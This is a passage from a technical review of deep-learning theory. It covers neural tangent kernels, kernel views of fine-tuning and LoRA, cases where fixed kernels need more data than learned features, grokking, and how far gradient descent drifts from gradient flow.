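This shows that frozen features can represent a function, but not that training will find it from limited data. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the output weights stops only where no small movement of the features would help either. But two methods can share their stopping points and still take different paths and predict differently on new inputs, and the exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured suggest that these two do. The argument also assumes a neuron in every direction, and a finite network with many inputs per neuron may have none close to the useful directions.

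In his experiments, Sernau trained a six-layer transformer for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. A transformer alternates attention layers with small two-layer networks, and he replaced those networks with one of several alternatives. The standard kernel construction did worse than ordinary two-layer networks, and also worse than two-layer networks whose first layer was frozen. The frozen version doesn't learn features either, so feature learning cannot explain why the kernel construction did worse than that version.

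Sernau then derived a kernel version of Adam, modified to average the size of recent gradients over all neurons so that the calculation stays finite at infinite width. After $t$ steps on single examples, the output is

$$f(x) = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i\,\Theta(x, x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)},$$

which is the ordinary kernel formula with an extra factor $c_i$ for each step. The factor contains the momentum and the adaptive step size, and the kernel itself remains fixed. Across a wide range of widths, this model closely tracked the networks with frozen features.

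This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The new kernel matched a network that does not learn features in the replaced layers, and Sernau left the comparison with ordinary networks at infinite width to future work. The optimizer also cannot explain every earlier gap. Arora and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, and the networks with pooling still beat the exactly solved kernel by five to seven points at every depth beyond three layers.

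### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In fine-tuning, the Taylor expansion is around the pretrained weights, so the kernel contains whatever features pretraining produced. The result that pretraining is useless in a kernel limit does not apply here, because it concerns networks that were in the kernel regime from random initialization.

The kernel can also be expected to move less when a pretrained model already does a new task fairly well, because the starting error is then small and the criterion $\kappa$ of Chizat and colleagues is proportional to it.

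Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested the kernel description on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on small samples from 14 language tasks and derived conditions under which the kernel should describe the result. The main condition is that the task must be natural for the pretrained model. For example, a classification task can be phrased as a text with a gap, which the model fills in as it did during pretraining. If a new output layer with random weights is attached instead, the starting error is as large as in training from scratch, and the argument from $\kappa$ no longer applies.

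They also extended the kernel to Adam. On the first step, Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own absolute value, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ and only the sign of the gradient matters. Later steps behave similarly as long as the gradients keep roughly the same size. If the step uses a single example $x'$ on which the output is too low, the output on another input $x$ changes by

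$$\eta \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_p}\;\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_p}\Big).$$

The sum replaces the tangent kernel, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a model has two weights and its gradients are $(3, 1)$ on $x$ and $(1, -2)$ on $x'$. The ordinary kernel is 1 in both directions. With sign updates, a step that raises the output on $x'$ raises the output on $x$ by $2\eta$, but a step that raises the output on $x$ lowers the output on $x'$ by $\eta$.

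The kernel view also helps to explain low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which many people use to adapt large models cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a product $UV$ of two much smaller matrices. The matrix $V$ has $k$ rows and starts with random entries, and $U$ starts at zero. Let $h$ be the vector that enters $W$ for input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient with respect to the vector that leaves it, with $h'$ and $\delta'$ for another input. Full fine-tuning of $W$ contributes $(\delta\cdot\delta')(h\cdot h')$ to the kernel. At the start of low-rank fine-tuning, the contribution is

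$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\;(Vh)\cdot(Vh').$$

If the entries of $V$ have variance $1/k$, the average of $(Vh)\cdot(Vh')$ over random draws of $V$ is exactly $h \cdot h'$, so fine-tuning in a small subspace starts, on average, with the same kernel as fine-tuning every weight. For an input compared with itself, the random error has a relative size of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 50% for $k = 8$ and 18% for $k = 64$. These errors partly cancel when many weight matrices contribute. Malladi and colleagues use a similar kernel argument to explain why fine-tuning in a small subspace can work nearly as well as changing every weight.

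The kernel stays close to this starting value only while $U$ is small compared with $V$. Once $U$ grows, $V$ receives gradients too and adds a second term to the kernel. Starting with a larger $V$ would keep training in the kernel regime for longer, since a smaller $U$ then produces the same change in the output.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied the common practice of training only the output layer first and then the whole model. They found that the first stage makes the output weights much larger, which reduces how far the features move in the second stage, the same effect as that of the output scale $\alpha$. They extended the analysis to low-rank fine-tuning, and experiments with a transformer on several language datasets supported their analysis.

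The kernel description should fail when the new task requires features that the pretrained model lacks, or when there is enough data to learn better ones. The experiments of Vyas and colleagues on pretrained kernels are consistent with this. A kernel learned from some data performed better than a random one, but as the dataset grew, the network that kept changing its features outperformed the learned kernel.

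## Tasks on which a fixed kernel needs more data (2019 to 2026)

On image data, trained networks improved more with each additional example than fixed kernels did. Images are too complicated to show where this advantage comes from, so theorists use artificial target functions, for which they can calculate how many examples each method needs. Most of these functions depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input.

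### Counting polynomials

The limiting kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Rotating all the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so a target such as $x_1^3 - 3x_1$, which depends only on the first coordinate, is as hard to learn with this kernel as the same cubic along any other direction.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out what this costs for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. On the sphere, every function splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of independent functions of degree exactly $k$ is

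$$B(d,k) = \frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1} \approx \frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

For $d = 100$, this gives 100 linear functions, 5,049 quadratic ones, 171,600 cubic ones and 4.4 million of degree four.

A kernel method trained on $m$ examples predicts with a weighted sum of $m$ functions $K(x, x_j)$. The degree-$k$ parts of these functions span at most $m$ of the $B(d,k)$ dimensions. Because the kernel has no preferred direction, this span is no better aligned with one target than with another, so even with the best possible weights, the sum explains on average at most a fraction $m/B(d,k)$ of the variance of a purely degree-$k$ target. With $d = 100$ and the cubic above, which is almost purely of degree three, 10,000 examples explain at most about 6% of the variance, and explaining half of it takes at least 85,800.

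The theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues is sharper when $d$ is large. If the number of examples is well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, kernel regression with little regularization learns the part of the target up to degree $\ell$ and essentially nothing above it. No other method that uses a rotation-invariant kernel does better. The result covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, so adding layers does not help. It does not cover convolutional kernels, which are not rotation-invariant.

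For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues take a single neuron, $\sigma(w_* \cdot x)$, as the target. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on one neuron with the same $\sigma$ learns this target from about $d \log d$ examples, or roughly 460 for $d = 100$, ignoring constants. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, a kernel method keeps a substantial error even when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of $d$. The comparison favors the network, which starts with the right nonlinearity and only has to find a direction. In 2019 they knew of no general theorem showing that gradient descent on an ordinary network finds a few relevant directions.

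### What the first gradient steps learn

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a single gradient step on the hidden weights of a two-layer network. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on one direction of the input, and the width, the dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. The step is close to a rank-one matrix that moves every neuron along the same vector, $\sum_i y_i x_i$, by an amount proportional to its output weight. That vector estimates the linear part of the target.

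They then fitted the output weights to fresh examples. If the step size stays fixed as the network widens, the network predicts better with the new features than with the random ones, but no better than the best linear function of the input. With a step size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, which matches Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization, the network predicts some targets better than a wide class of kernels, including its own tangent kernel.

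Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, allow the target to be a polynomial of degree $k$ in $q$ directions. They first subtract the best linear fit from the labels, which exposes the next term in the gradient. For neuron $j$ this term is proportional to $\bar H v_j$, where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the input. A large step, with weight decay set to cancel the starting weights, leaves $v_j$ close to a multiple of $\bar H v_j$, which lies in the span of the relevant directions. Training the output weights on these features takes about

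$$d^2 q + d\,q^k$$

examples in total, compared with about $d^k$ for a kernel. For a degree-four polynomial of one direction and $d = 100$, that is 10,100 against 100 million, again without constants.

The $d^2$ comes from noise in the gradient estimate. A random unit vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along a given direction, so the useful part of the gradient is about that long. The error from estimating the gradient with $m$ examples has length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is smaller than the useful part only when $m$ exceeds $d^2$.

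The theorem requires $\bar H$ to have rank $q$. The cubic $x_1^3 - 3x_1$ fails this condition because its second derivative, $6x_1$, averages to zero. Damian and colleagues estimate that gradient methods need at least $d^{k/2}$ examples to learn some degree-$k$ polynomials that fail it. Their lower bound applies to learners that receive only noisy averages of the labels times functions of the input, and they convert it to a number of examples heuristically.

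A later result gets around this obstacle by taking many steps on the same examples and by allowing losses other than the squared loss. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, early training acts on each neuron roughly like repeated multiplication by the matrix

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell_i\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at zero. With the squared loss, $\ell_i = -y_i$, and the cubic's labels are uncorrelated with $x_1^2$. Their absolute values are correlated with it, though, since large labels of either sign occur mostly where $x_1$ is large. A loss that treats positive and negative errors differently can therefore reveal the direction.

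The number of multiplications by the matrix must be neither too small nor too large. For example, suppose the matrix has eigenvalue 1 for one relevant direction, 0.8 for a second and 0.5 for a noise direction. After ten steps, the second direction retains 11% of its strength relative to the first, and the noise direction retains 0.1%. After 50 steps, the second direction has also nearly vanished, and every neuron points the same way. Stopping after the noise has faded but before the second direction has leaves neurons that span both relevant directions. The argument also needs a moderately large step size.

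Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained in this way needs about $d$ examples and $d^2$ computing time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$. No method could succeed with a smaller power of $d$. The theorem covers polynomials of fixed degree on Gaussian inputs. It assumes that every relevant direction appears in the matrix from the start, which excludes targets where some directions appear only after the network has learned others.

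### Staircases

Targets in which one direction reveals the next are the subject of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), *The merged-staircase property*. The inputs are strings of $d$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on a few unknown coordinates $z_1, z_2, \dots$ Two examples are

$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

Any method that is linear in a fixed set of features, whether or not its kernel is rotation-invariant, needs at least about $d^3$ examples to learn $h_1$ or $h_2$ for every choice of coordinates. A two-layer network in the mean-field regime learns $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but cannot learn $h_1$ from that many.

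The difference comes from how a neuron's weights $u_1, u_2, u_3$ on the three relevant coordinates start to grow. In the limit of large $d$, all three start at zero. In $h_2$, the term $z_1$ makes $u_1$ grow at a constant rate. The term $z_1 z_2$ then makes $u_2$ grow at a rate proportional to $u_1$, and $z_1 z_2 z_3$ makes $u_3$ grow at a rate proportional to $u_1 u_2$. With all constants set to 1, the weights grow early on like $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$. In $h_1$, each weight's growth rate is proportional to the product of the other two, so all three stay at zero.

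A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The function $z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3$ lacks it because its second product adds two. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for learning from order $d$ examples and that it suffices for almost all choices of the coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, swapping $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ leaves $z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_3 + z_2 z_4$ unchanged, and the network cannot learn which of $z_3$ and $z_4$ multiplies $z_1$.

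Their proof follows a continuous flow, which stays close to the actual training only for a bounded time and a small enough step size. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), the same three researchers drop the mean-field and gradient-flow approximations, because these prevent a full count of the training time for harder functions. They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new coordinates that any of its products adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that the running time of stochastic gradient descent is about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, which would be $d^2$ for $h_2$ and for $z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3$, and $d^3$ for $h_1$. They prove a version of this for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, under extra assumptions about the training procedure.

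### Structured inputs

Kernels do much better on images than these theorems would suggest, and the reason may lie in the inputs. In Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, the target depends on a subspace of dimension $d_0$, and the inputs vary more inside that subspace than outside it. If the variance per coordinate is $s$ times larger inside, the cost of kernel regression depends on the effective dimension

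$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0,\; d/s),$$

and learning a degree-$k$ polynomial takes about $d_{\text{eff}}^k$ examples. The table shows what this means for $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_0 = 16$, the dimensions they used in their simulations.

| Variance ratio $s$ | Effective dimension | Examples for a cubic, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 4,096 |

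Most of the variation in natural images lies in the low frequencies (the smooth, large-scale patterns), and an image's class depends mostly on those too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On the original images, the kernels were about as accurate as a trained two-layer network. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images, which made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. The kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. On CIFAR-10, replacing the low frequencies with noise likewise reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network's kernel faster than that of the network itself.

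Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that trained features can keep their advantage over fixed ones even when a method has to work for every input distribution. The input consists of $M$ blocks of $M^2$ bits. The label is positive if at least one block satisfies its own hidden rule, which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0. A two-layer ReLU network takes one noisy gradient step on its hidden weights, after which some neurons count how many bits of a block violate a condition inferred from the examples. Training the output weights then brings the expected error below any chosen level, under any distribution, in roughly $e^{M^{2/3}}$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Any fixed list of features that can represent all these functions with a linear rule needs at least $2^{cM}$ entries, for some constant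 $c > 0$, which is more than any fixed power of the training time. The theorem compares computing time with the number of features and does not settle whether fixed features need more examples. The network also has separate neurons for each block, so its design already reflects part of the problem's structure.

Depth can make a fixed kernel need more data than the best possible method even when the input dimension is small. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) considers a sawtooth made by composing $L$ simple layers, each of which doubles the number of teeth. The tangent kernel needs on the order of $4^L$ examples, because the number it needs grows with the square of the frequency. The best possible method needs on the order of $L^3$ to $L^4$. At 12 layers, ignoring constants, the kernel needs about 17 million examples and the best method needs between 1,728 and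 20,736. This does not establish that gradient descent can learn the sawtooth from the smaller number of examples.

### Grokking as a late change of regime

For a wide range of dataset sizes, a network has enough examples to learn the right features but a fixed kernel has too few to predict well. A network that starts near the kernel regime could therefore fit its training examples first and learn those features later. This is one proposed explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data but predicts poorly on new data until much later in training.

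Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in 2022. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. It answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues tested the kernel explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial target with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network first approached the kernel regression solution for its initial features, with a low training loss and a high test loss. Later its features aligned with the target and the test loss fell. Changing the output scale, the $\alpha$ of Chizat and colleagues, changed the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. The delay also required an initial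 kernel poorly matched to the target and a dataset of intermediate size.

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, by Hu, Xiao and colleagues, proves a theorem about the early phase of training. For the first steps, on the order of $d \log d/\eta$ of them for input dimension $d$ and learning rate $\eta$, a two-layer network only slightly wider than $d$ makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model trained on simple functions of the input. For well-conditioned data, this is long enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit. The network may leave the kernel regime afterwards, but the theorem does not cover that phase, so it does not prove that generalization comes late.

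The kernel explanation may not cover every case of grokking. Without weight decay, the gradient vanishes when the training error reaches zero, so the features have to change before then. With weight decay, the weights and the kernel keep changing afterward. The two mechanisms can produce similar curves. Huang and Deng describe the change from lazy training to feature learning as a crossover, and whether it is sharp depends on the model.

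### What carries over to a second task

Damian and colleagues also proved that a network pretrained on one polynomial of $q$ directions can learn a second polynomial of the same directions, of degree $k$, by retraining only its output weights. This takes about $q^k$ new examples, regardless of $d$. For three directions and degree four, that is about 81 examples, ignoring constants.

In an online debate, some participants argued that a kernel fixed at initialization carries almost nothing from one task to the next. The formula for the trained network shows why. Suppose that training on a first task has produced the function $f_A$, and training continues on a second task with inputs $X$ and targets $y$. The final prediction is

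$$f_A(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(y - f_A(X)\big),$$

which is $f_A$ plus kernel regression on the difference between the tasks. If both tasks have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2 - 2\rho$. Assuming that the difference is otherwise about as hard to learn as the second task itself, pretraining helps only if $\rho$ is above one half. If the tasks are uncorrelated, it doubles the variance that the kernel has to learn, and if the second task is the first with its sign flipped, it quadruples it. Two tasks can both depend on whether a picture contains eyes and still be uncorrelated.

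The kernel may need many examples to learn a function even though it can approximate any function on inputs of a fixed dimension, a fact raised in reply. The cubic $x_1^3 - 3x_1$ has a short formula, yet in 100 dimensions the kernel gives it no more weight than any of the other 171,599 independent cubics. Showing that random networks tend to produce simple functions does not establish that a method favours simple functions in general, because such a method would have to favour all of them.

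Another reply was that a feature need not be a single neuron. Interpretability researchers often study combinations of activations, and some of these do change by a finite amount, in line with what St-Arnaud and colleagues measured. This is a fair objection to the claim that nothing inside the network changes, but it does not show that training on one task helps the network learn a second, because learning on the second task depends on the kernel, which stays the same.

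Some participants also suggested that a large random network might already contain useful detectors, or that a better starting function might speed up training and select a better solution among the many that fit the data. A starting function can do both, but only through the term $f_A$ in the formula. Even if the network starts with useful detectors, a fixed kernel averages over them and the useless ones. The sceptics also doubted, for reasons unrelated to features, that kernels could match networks on the original task, and they asked for experiments on transfer. Yang and Hu's word embeddings are one such test, and the kernel version failed it. The argument does not cover fine-tuning, where the kernel is taken at the pretrained weights.

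## How far gradient descent drifts from gradient flow in weight space (2020 to 2022)

With a fixed kernel, the discretization error has an exact formula, and in stable training it vanishes by the end. Networks that learn features have no such formula, and because their kernels change during training, gradient descent and gradient flow can end at different weights. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers studied this difference with tools from numerical analysis that apply to any smooth loss, at any network width.

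### The gap after one step

Suppose that gradient descent and the flow start a step at the same weights. By the Taylor expansion from the background section, the gap between them at the end of the step is

$$w(\eta) - w_1 \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, H\,\nabla L.$$

Gradient descent gets ahead of gradient flow where the loss surface curves upward, because the flow slows down there, and falls behind where the surface curves downward, because the flow speeds up.

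A gradient descent step has length $\eta\|\nabla L\|$. The Hessian multiplies a vector's length by at most $\lambda$, the largest absolute value of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow after one step is at most about $\eta\lambda/2$ times the length of the step. At $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, that is 5%.

### The number of weights

The number of weights, which is in the billions for large networks, affects the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow only through the Hessian and the gradient. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature $\lambda_i$, where the gradient has component $g_i$, the gap is $\frac12\eta^2\lambda_i g_i$. Directions in which the loss surface is flat therefore add nothing, however many there are.

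If the extra directions are not flat, the absolute gap grows. For example, with $L = \frac12 w^2$, a single weight that starts at 1, and $\eta = 0.1$, one step of gradient descent reaches 0.9 and the flow reaches 0.9048, a gap of 0.0048. With a million independent copies of this weight, every coordinate has the same gap, so the Euclidean length of the total gap is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ times larger, or 4.8. The length of the step also grows by a factor of 1,000, from 0.1 to 100, so the error is 4.8% of the distance travelled in both cases.

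With the squared loss, a network's gradient is a combination of $m$ vectors, one for each training example, so at any moment it lies in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. In the NTK parameterization, the gradient's length does not grow with the network's width. In the standard parameterization, both the gradient and the sharpness grow with width, so the same step size gives a larger discretization error.

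Having many dimensions could even slow the growth of the total error over a long run. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so $k$ unrelated errors of equal size add up to only about $\sqrt{k}$ times one of them. But successive steps of gradient descent usually have similar gradients and Hessians, so for a safe bound we have to assume that the errors point in the same direction.

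### How errors grow over many steps

After the first step, the two paths are at different points, and the gradients there differ too. To leading order, the gap $e_k = w(k\eta) - w_k$ follows

$$e_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta H)\, e_k + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, H\,\nabla L.$$

The first term shows how the curvature of the loss surface changes the existing error, and the second is the error added by the new step. Small steps shrink the existing error along directions of positive curvature and enlarge it along directions of negative curvature.

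Elkabetz and Cohen turned this into a bound with a classical theorem about approximate solutions of differential equations. The theorem needs two quantities. One is the error in the velocity of the approximate path. Gradient descent uses a gradient that is out of date by at most one step. If the gradient's length is at most $\gamma$ near the path and the Hessian's eigenvalues are at most $\beta$ in absolute value, the velocity error is at most $\beta\gamma\eta$. The other quantity is the rate $m$ at which neighbouring paths of the flow separate, which is minus the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If $m$ is constant, the gap at time $t$ is at most

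$$\beta\gamma\eta\;\frac{e^{mt} - 1}{m}.$$

Solving for $\eta$ gives a step size that keeps the gap below a chosen $\varepsilon$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Training time | Strongly convex, $m = -1$ | Convex, $m = 0$ | Non-convex, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

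On a strongly convex loss, where every curvature is above some positive number, a single step size can keep gradient descent close to gradient flow for any length of time. On a convex loss, the step size must shrink in proportion to one over the time, and with negative curvature it must shrink exponentially with time. Sharpness changes the required step size only by a multiplicative factor, not through the exponent.

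Elkabetz and Cohen constructed a loss for which exponential growth of the gap is unavoidable. Its surface first curves downward twice as strongly in one coordinate as in another. Gradient descent underestimates the faster growth by more, so it leaves this region in a slightly wrong direction. The surface then curves downward equally in both coordinates, and the gap grows like $e^{at}$, where $a$ is the size of the curvature. No iterate comes within $\varepsilon$ of the flow's position at time $t$ unless the step size $\eta$ is below $10^{14}\,\varepsilon\, e^{-at}/a$. Because of the factor $10^{14}$, this restriction matters only once $at$ is around 30. The weights also grow exponentially in this example, so the gap as a fraction of the distance travelled stays roughly proportional to $\eta$. That fraction can become large where a ridge separates two valleys and gradient descent and the flow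 enter different ones.

### Why the paths of networks are roughly convex

The loss of a network with three or more layers has points where the curvature is arbitrarily negative. Elkabetz and Cohen argue that gradient flow avoids these points if the weights start near zero. Their analysis covers networks whose activation function is linear on each side of zero, such as the ReLU.

The Hessian of the loss is a sum of two parts. One has no negative eigenvalues because the loss is convex in the network's outputs. The other is proportional to the errors and to products of the weights in different layers. Negative curvature can therefore be large only if the errors are large and some layers have large weights, so it is small early in training if the weights start near zero, and small at the end, when the errors are small.

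The weights in between could still cause problems, because multiplying one layer by 100 and dividing another by 100 doesn't change the outputs. Gradient flow avoids this by conserving the difference between the squared sizes of any two layers, so layers that start small stay nearly balanced.

The smallest deep example is a chain of three weights, $f = w_1 w_2 w_3$, with target 1. The weights $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(10, 0.01, 0.01)$ both give an output of 0.001, but the most negative curvature is −0.20 at the first point and −9.97 at the second. From the first point, the flow keeps the three weights equal. The most negative curvature along its path is about −0.70, and the negative curvature disappears once the output passes 0.4. A small early error can grow by a factor of at most about 33 along this path. Starting ten times closer to zero raises the factor to about 3,300, because the flow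 then spends longer near the origin, where it moves slowly.

For deep linear networks, Elkabetz and Cohen turned this argument into a convergence proof for gradient descent. The proof covers networks of any fixed width with a single output, trained on suitably normalized data from a small, balanced random initialization. With probability one, gradient descent from such an initialization reaches the global minimum if the step size is small enough. For three layers, a well-aligned initialization of the largest size allowed and a target loss within 0.01 of the minimum, the proof's formula gives a step size of about $5 \times 10^{-24}$.

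In practice, runs with much larger steps stayed close together. The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, with and without ReLUs, trained on MNIST with a step size of 0.001. The runs were repeated with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, and the weights were compared at equal training times. The differences between runs were small compared with the distance the weights had travelled, and convolutional networks gave similar results. This is good evidence that the flow describes full-batch training at that step size, but weak evidence for steps a hundred times larger. The theorem covers only the smooth regions between the kinks of the ReLU.

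Elkabetz and Cohen also suggest a reason why weight decay sometimes lowers the training loss. A decay of strength $\mu$ adds $\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which reduces negative curvature and so keeps gradient descent closer to the flow. They did not test this explanation.

### A flow that includes the step size

Since the leading error is known, one can add a term to the flow that cancels it. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, did this with backward error analysis, a method that looks for a modified equation whose solution the discrete steps follow more closely. Start from

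$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L + \eta\, c(w)$$

with an unknown correction $c$. Over a time $\eta$, this flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L + \eta^2\Big(c + \frac12 H\,\nabla L\Big) + \dots$$

Gradient descent moves them by the first term alone, so the bracket has to vanish, which gives $c = -\frac12 H\,\nabla L$. This is also $-\frac14\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the corrected flow is the gradient flow of another loss:

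$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2.$$

The error after one step falls from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), which Barrett and Dherin co-wrote, gives the same derivation and notes that the method assumes the function is analytic near the current weights, an assumption that fails at the kinks of the ReLU.

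The added term penalizes steep parts of the surface, and Barrett and Dherin describe it as a regularizer built into gradient descent. They write its strength as $\eta P/4$, where $P$ is the number of weights, and predict stronger regularization in larger models. But this strength multiplies the squared gradient averaged over the weights, so $P$ cancels and the penalty is $\eta/4$ times the total squared gradient. At the same learning rate, a larger network therefore has a larger penalty only if its gradient has a larger norm.

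The penalty is zero at every point where the loss is zero, so it doesn't create new global minima. When there are many of them, it can change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin show this with a model of two weights, $f = ab$ for an input of 1. With target 1, the minima form the curve $ab = 1$, and the sharpness at each of them is $a^2 + b^2$. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde L = L\,\Big(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}(a^2 + b^2)\Big),$$

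which favours the flatter minima. From the starting point $a = 2$, $b = 0$, gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 4.47, and gradient descent with $\eta = 0.2$ ends at 4.32. The corrected flow ends at 4.41, so it accounts for about 40% of the difference. At $\eta = 0.05$ it accounts for about 80%.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Barrett and Dherin found that larger step sizes led to smaller gradients relative to the loss, flatter minima and higher test accuracy. Because larger steps could improve accuracy for other reasons, they also added the penalty explicitly, at a strength they chose, and again saw higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

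The correction does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum, because every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the corrected loss. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the range of step sizes for which one correction term is enough, but their experiments suggest that it overlaps with the step sizes in common use. A general theorem puts the upper end of the range at a constant times $R/M$, where $M$ bounds the size of the gradient within a distance $R$ of the start.

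*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the calculation to Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp. The correction involves a slightly modified sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, it either penalizes this sum or, more typically, works against reducing it.

### Measuring the error in a network

Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the correction to all orders in $\eta$ and measured the errors. The correction, which Miyagawa calls a counter term, is a power series. Its first two terms turn the flow into

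$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\eta}{2} H\,\nabla L - \eta^2\Big(\frac13 H^2\,\nabla L + \frac1{12}\,\nabla L^\top\,(\nabla H)\,\nabla L\Big) - \dots$$

Each further term needs one more derivative of the loss. Computing third derivatives takes too much memory for a network, so the experiments use only the first correction.

For the plain flow, Miyagawa drops the effect of old errors on new ones and adds up the one-step gaps:

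$$e_k \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{s=0}^{k-1} H\,\nabla L(w(s\eta)).$$

Along the flow, the gradient changes at the rate $-H\,\nabla L$, so this sum is close to $\frac{\eta}{2}\big(\nabla L(w(0)) - \nabla L(w(k\eta))\big)$. The predicted error is half the step size times the total change in the gradient, and it should grow most while the gradient is falling fastest.

The experiment matched that pattern. Miyagawa trained a three-layer network with a smooth nonlinearity on all 60,000 MNIST training images at once, and simulated the flow with steps of $10^{-5}$. At a step size of 0.01, the gap between gradient descent and the flow was at most about 1% of the length of the weight vector, and most of it arose in the first 100 steps. At 0.1, the gap grew very large. The corrected flow reduced the gap at the smaller step sizes. The reported curves come from a single random seed, though other seeds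 gave similar results.

The sum is reliable for a fixed number of small steps, but not for a fixed training time. On the quadratic $\frac12 w^2$ with $\eta = 0.1$, starting from $w = 1$, it gives a gap of 0.033 after ten steps, and the actual gap is 0.019. After 100 steps it gives 0.053, but the actual gap is about 0.00002 because positive curvature has shrunk the earlier errors. In a network with many flat directions, the errors along those directions remain.

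Such measurements also depend on how the reference flow is computed. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovered the coefficient of Barrett and Dherin's term numerically by subtracting the flow's movement over a time $\eta$ from an actual step. Subtracting $-\eta\,\nabla L$ instead would leave exactly zero, since $-\eta\,\nabla L$ is the step itself. Simulating the flow with smaller steps of gradient descent adds some of the same error back, so the reference needs a more accurate solver. This effect was minor for Miyagawa, who simulated the flow with steps of $10^{-5}$, 1,000 times smaller than the step size of 0.01.

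### A layer for which small errors add up

In some layers the plain flow predicts the wrong outcome even when every step is small. Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, rescales the values that a layer passes on. Multiplying all the weights of the layer before it by any positive number therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, so the gradient with respect to those weights is always perpendicular to them. A step perpendicular to the weight vector makes it longer, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ increases the vector's squared length $r^2$ by $\eta^2$ times the squared length of the gradient. Under the flow, $r$ stays constant.

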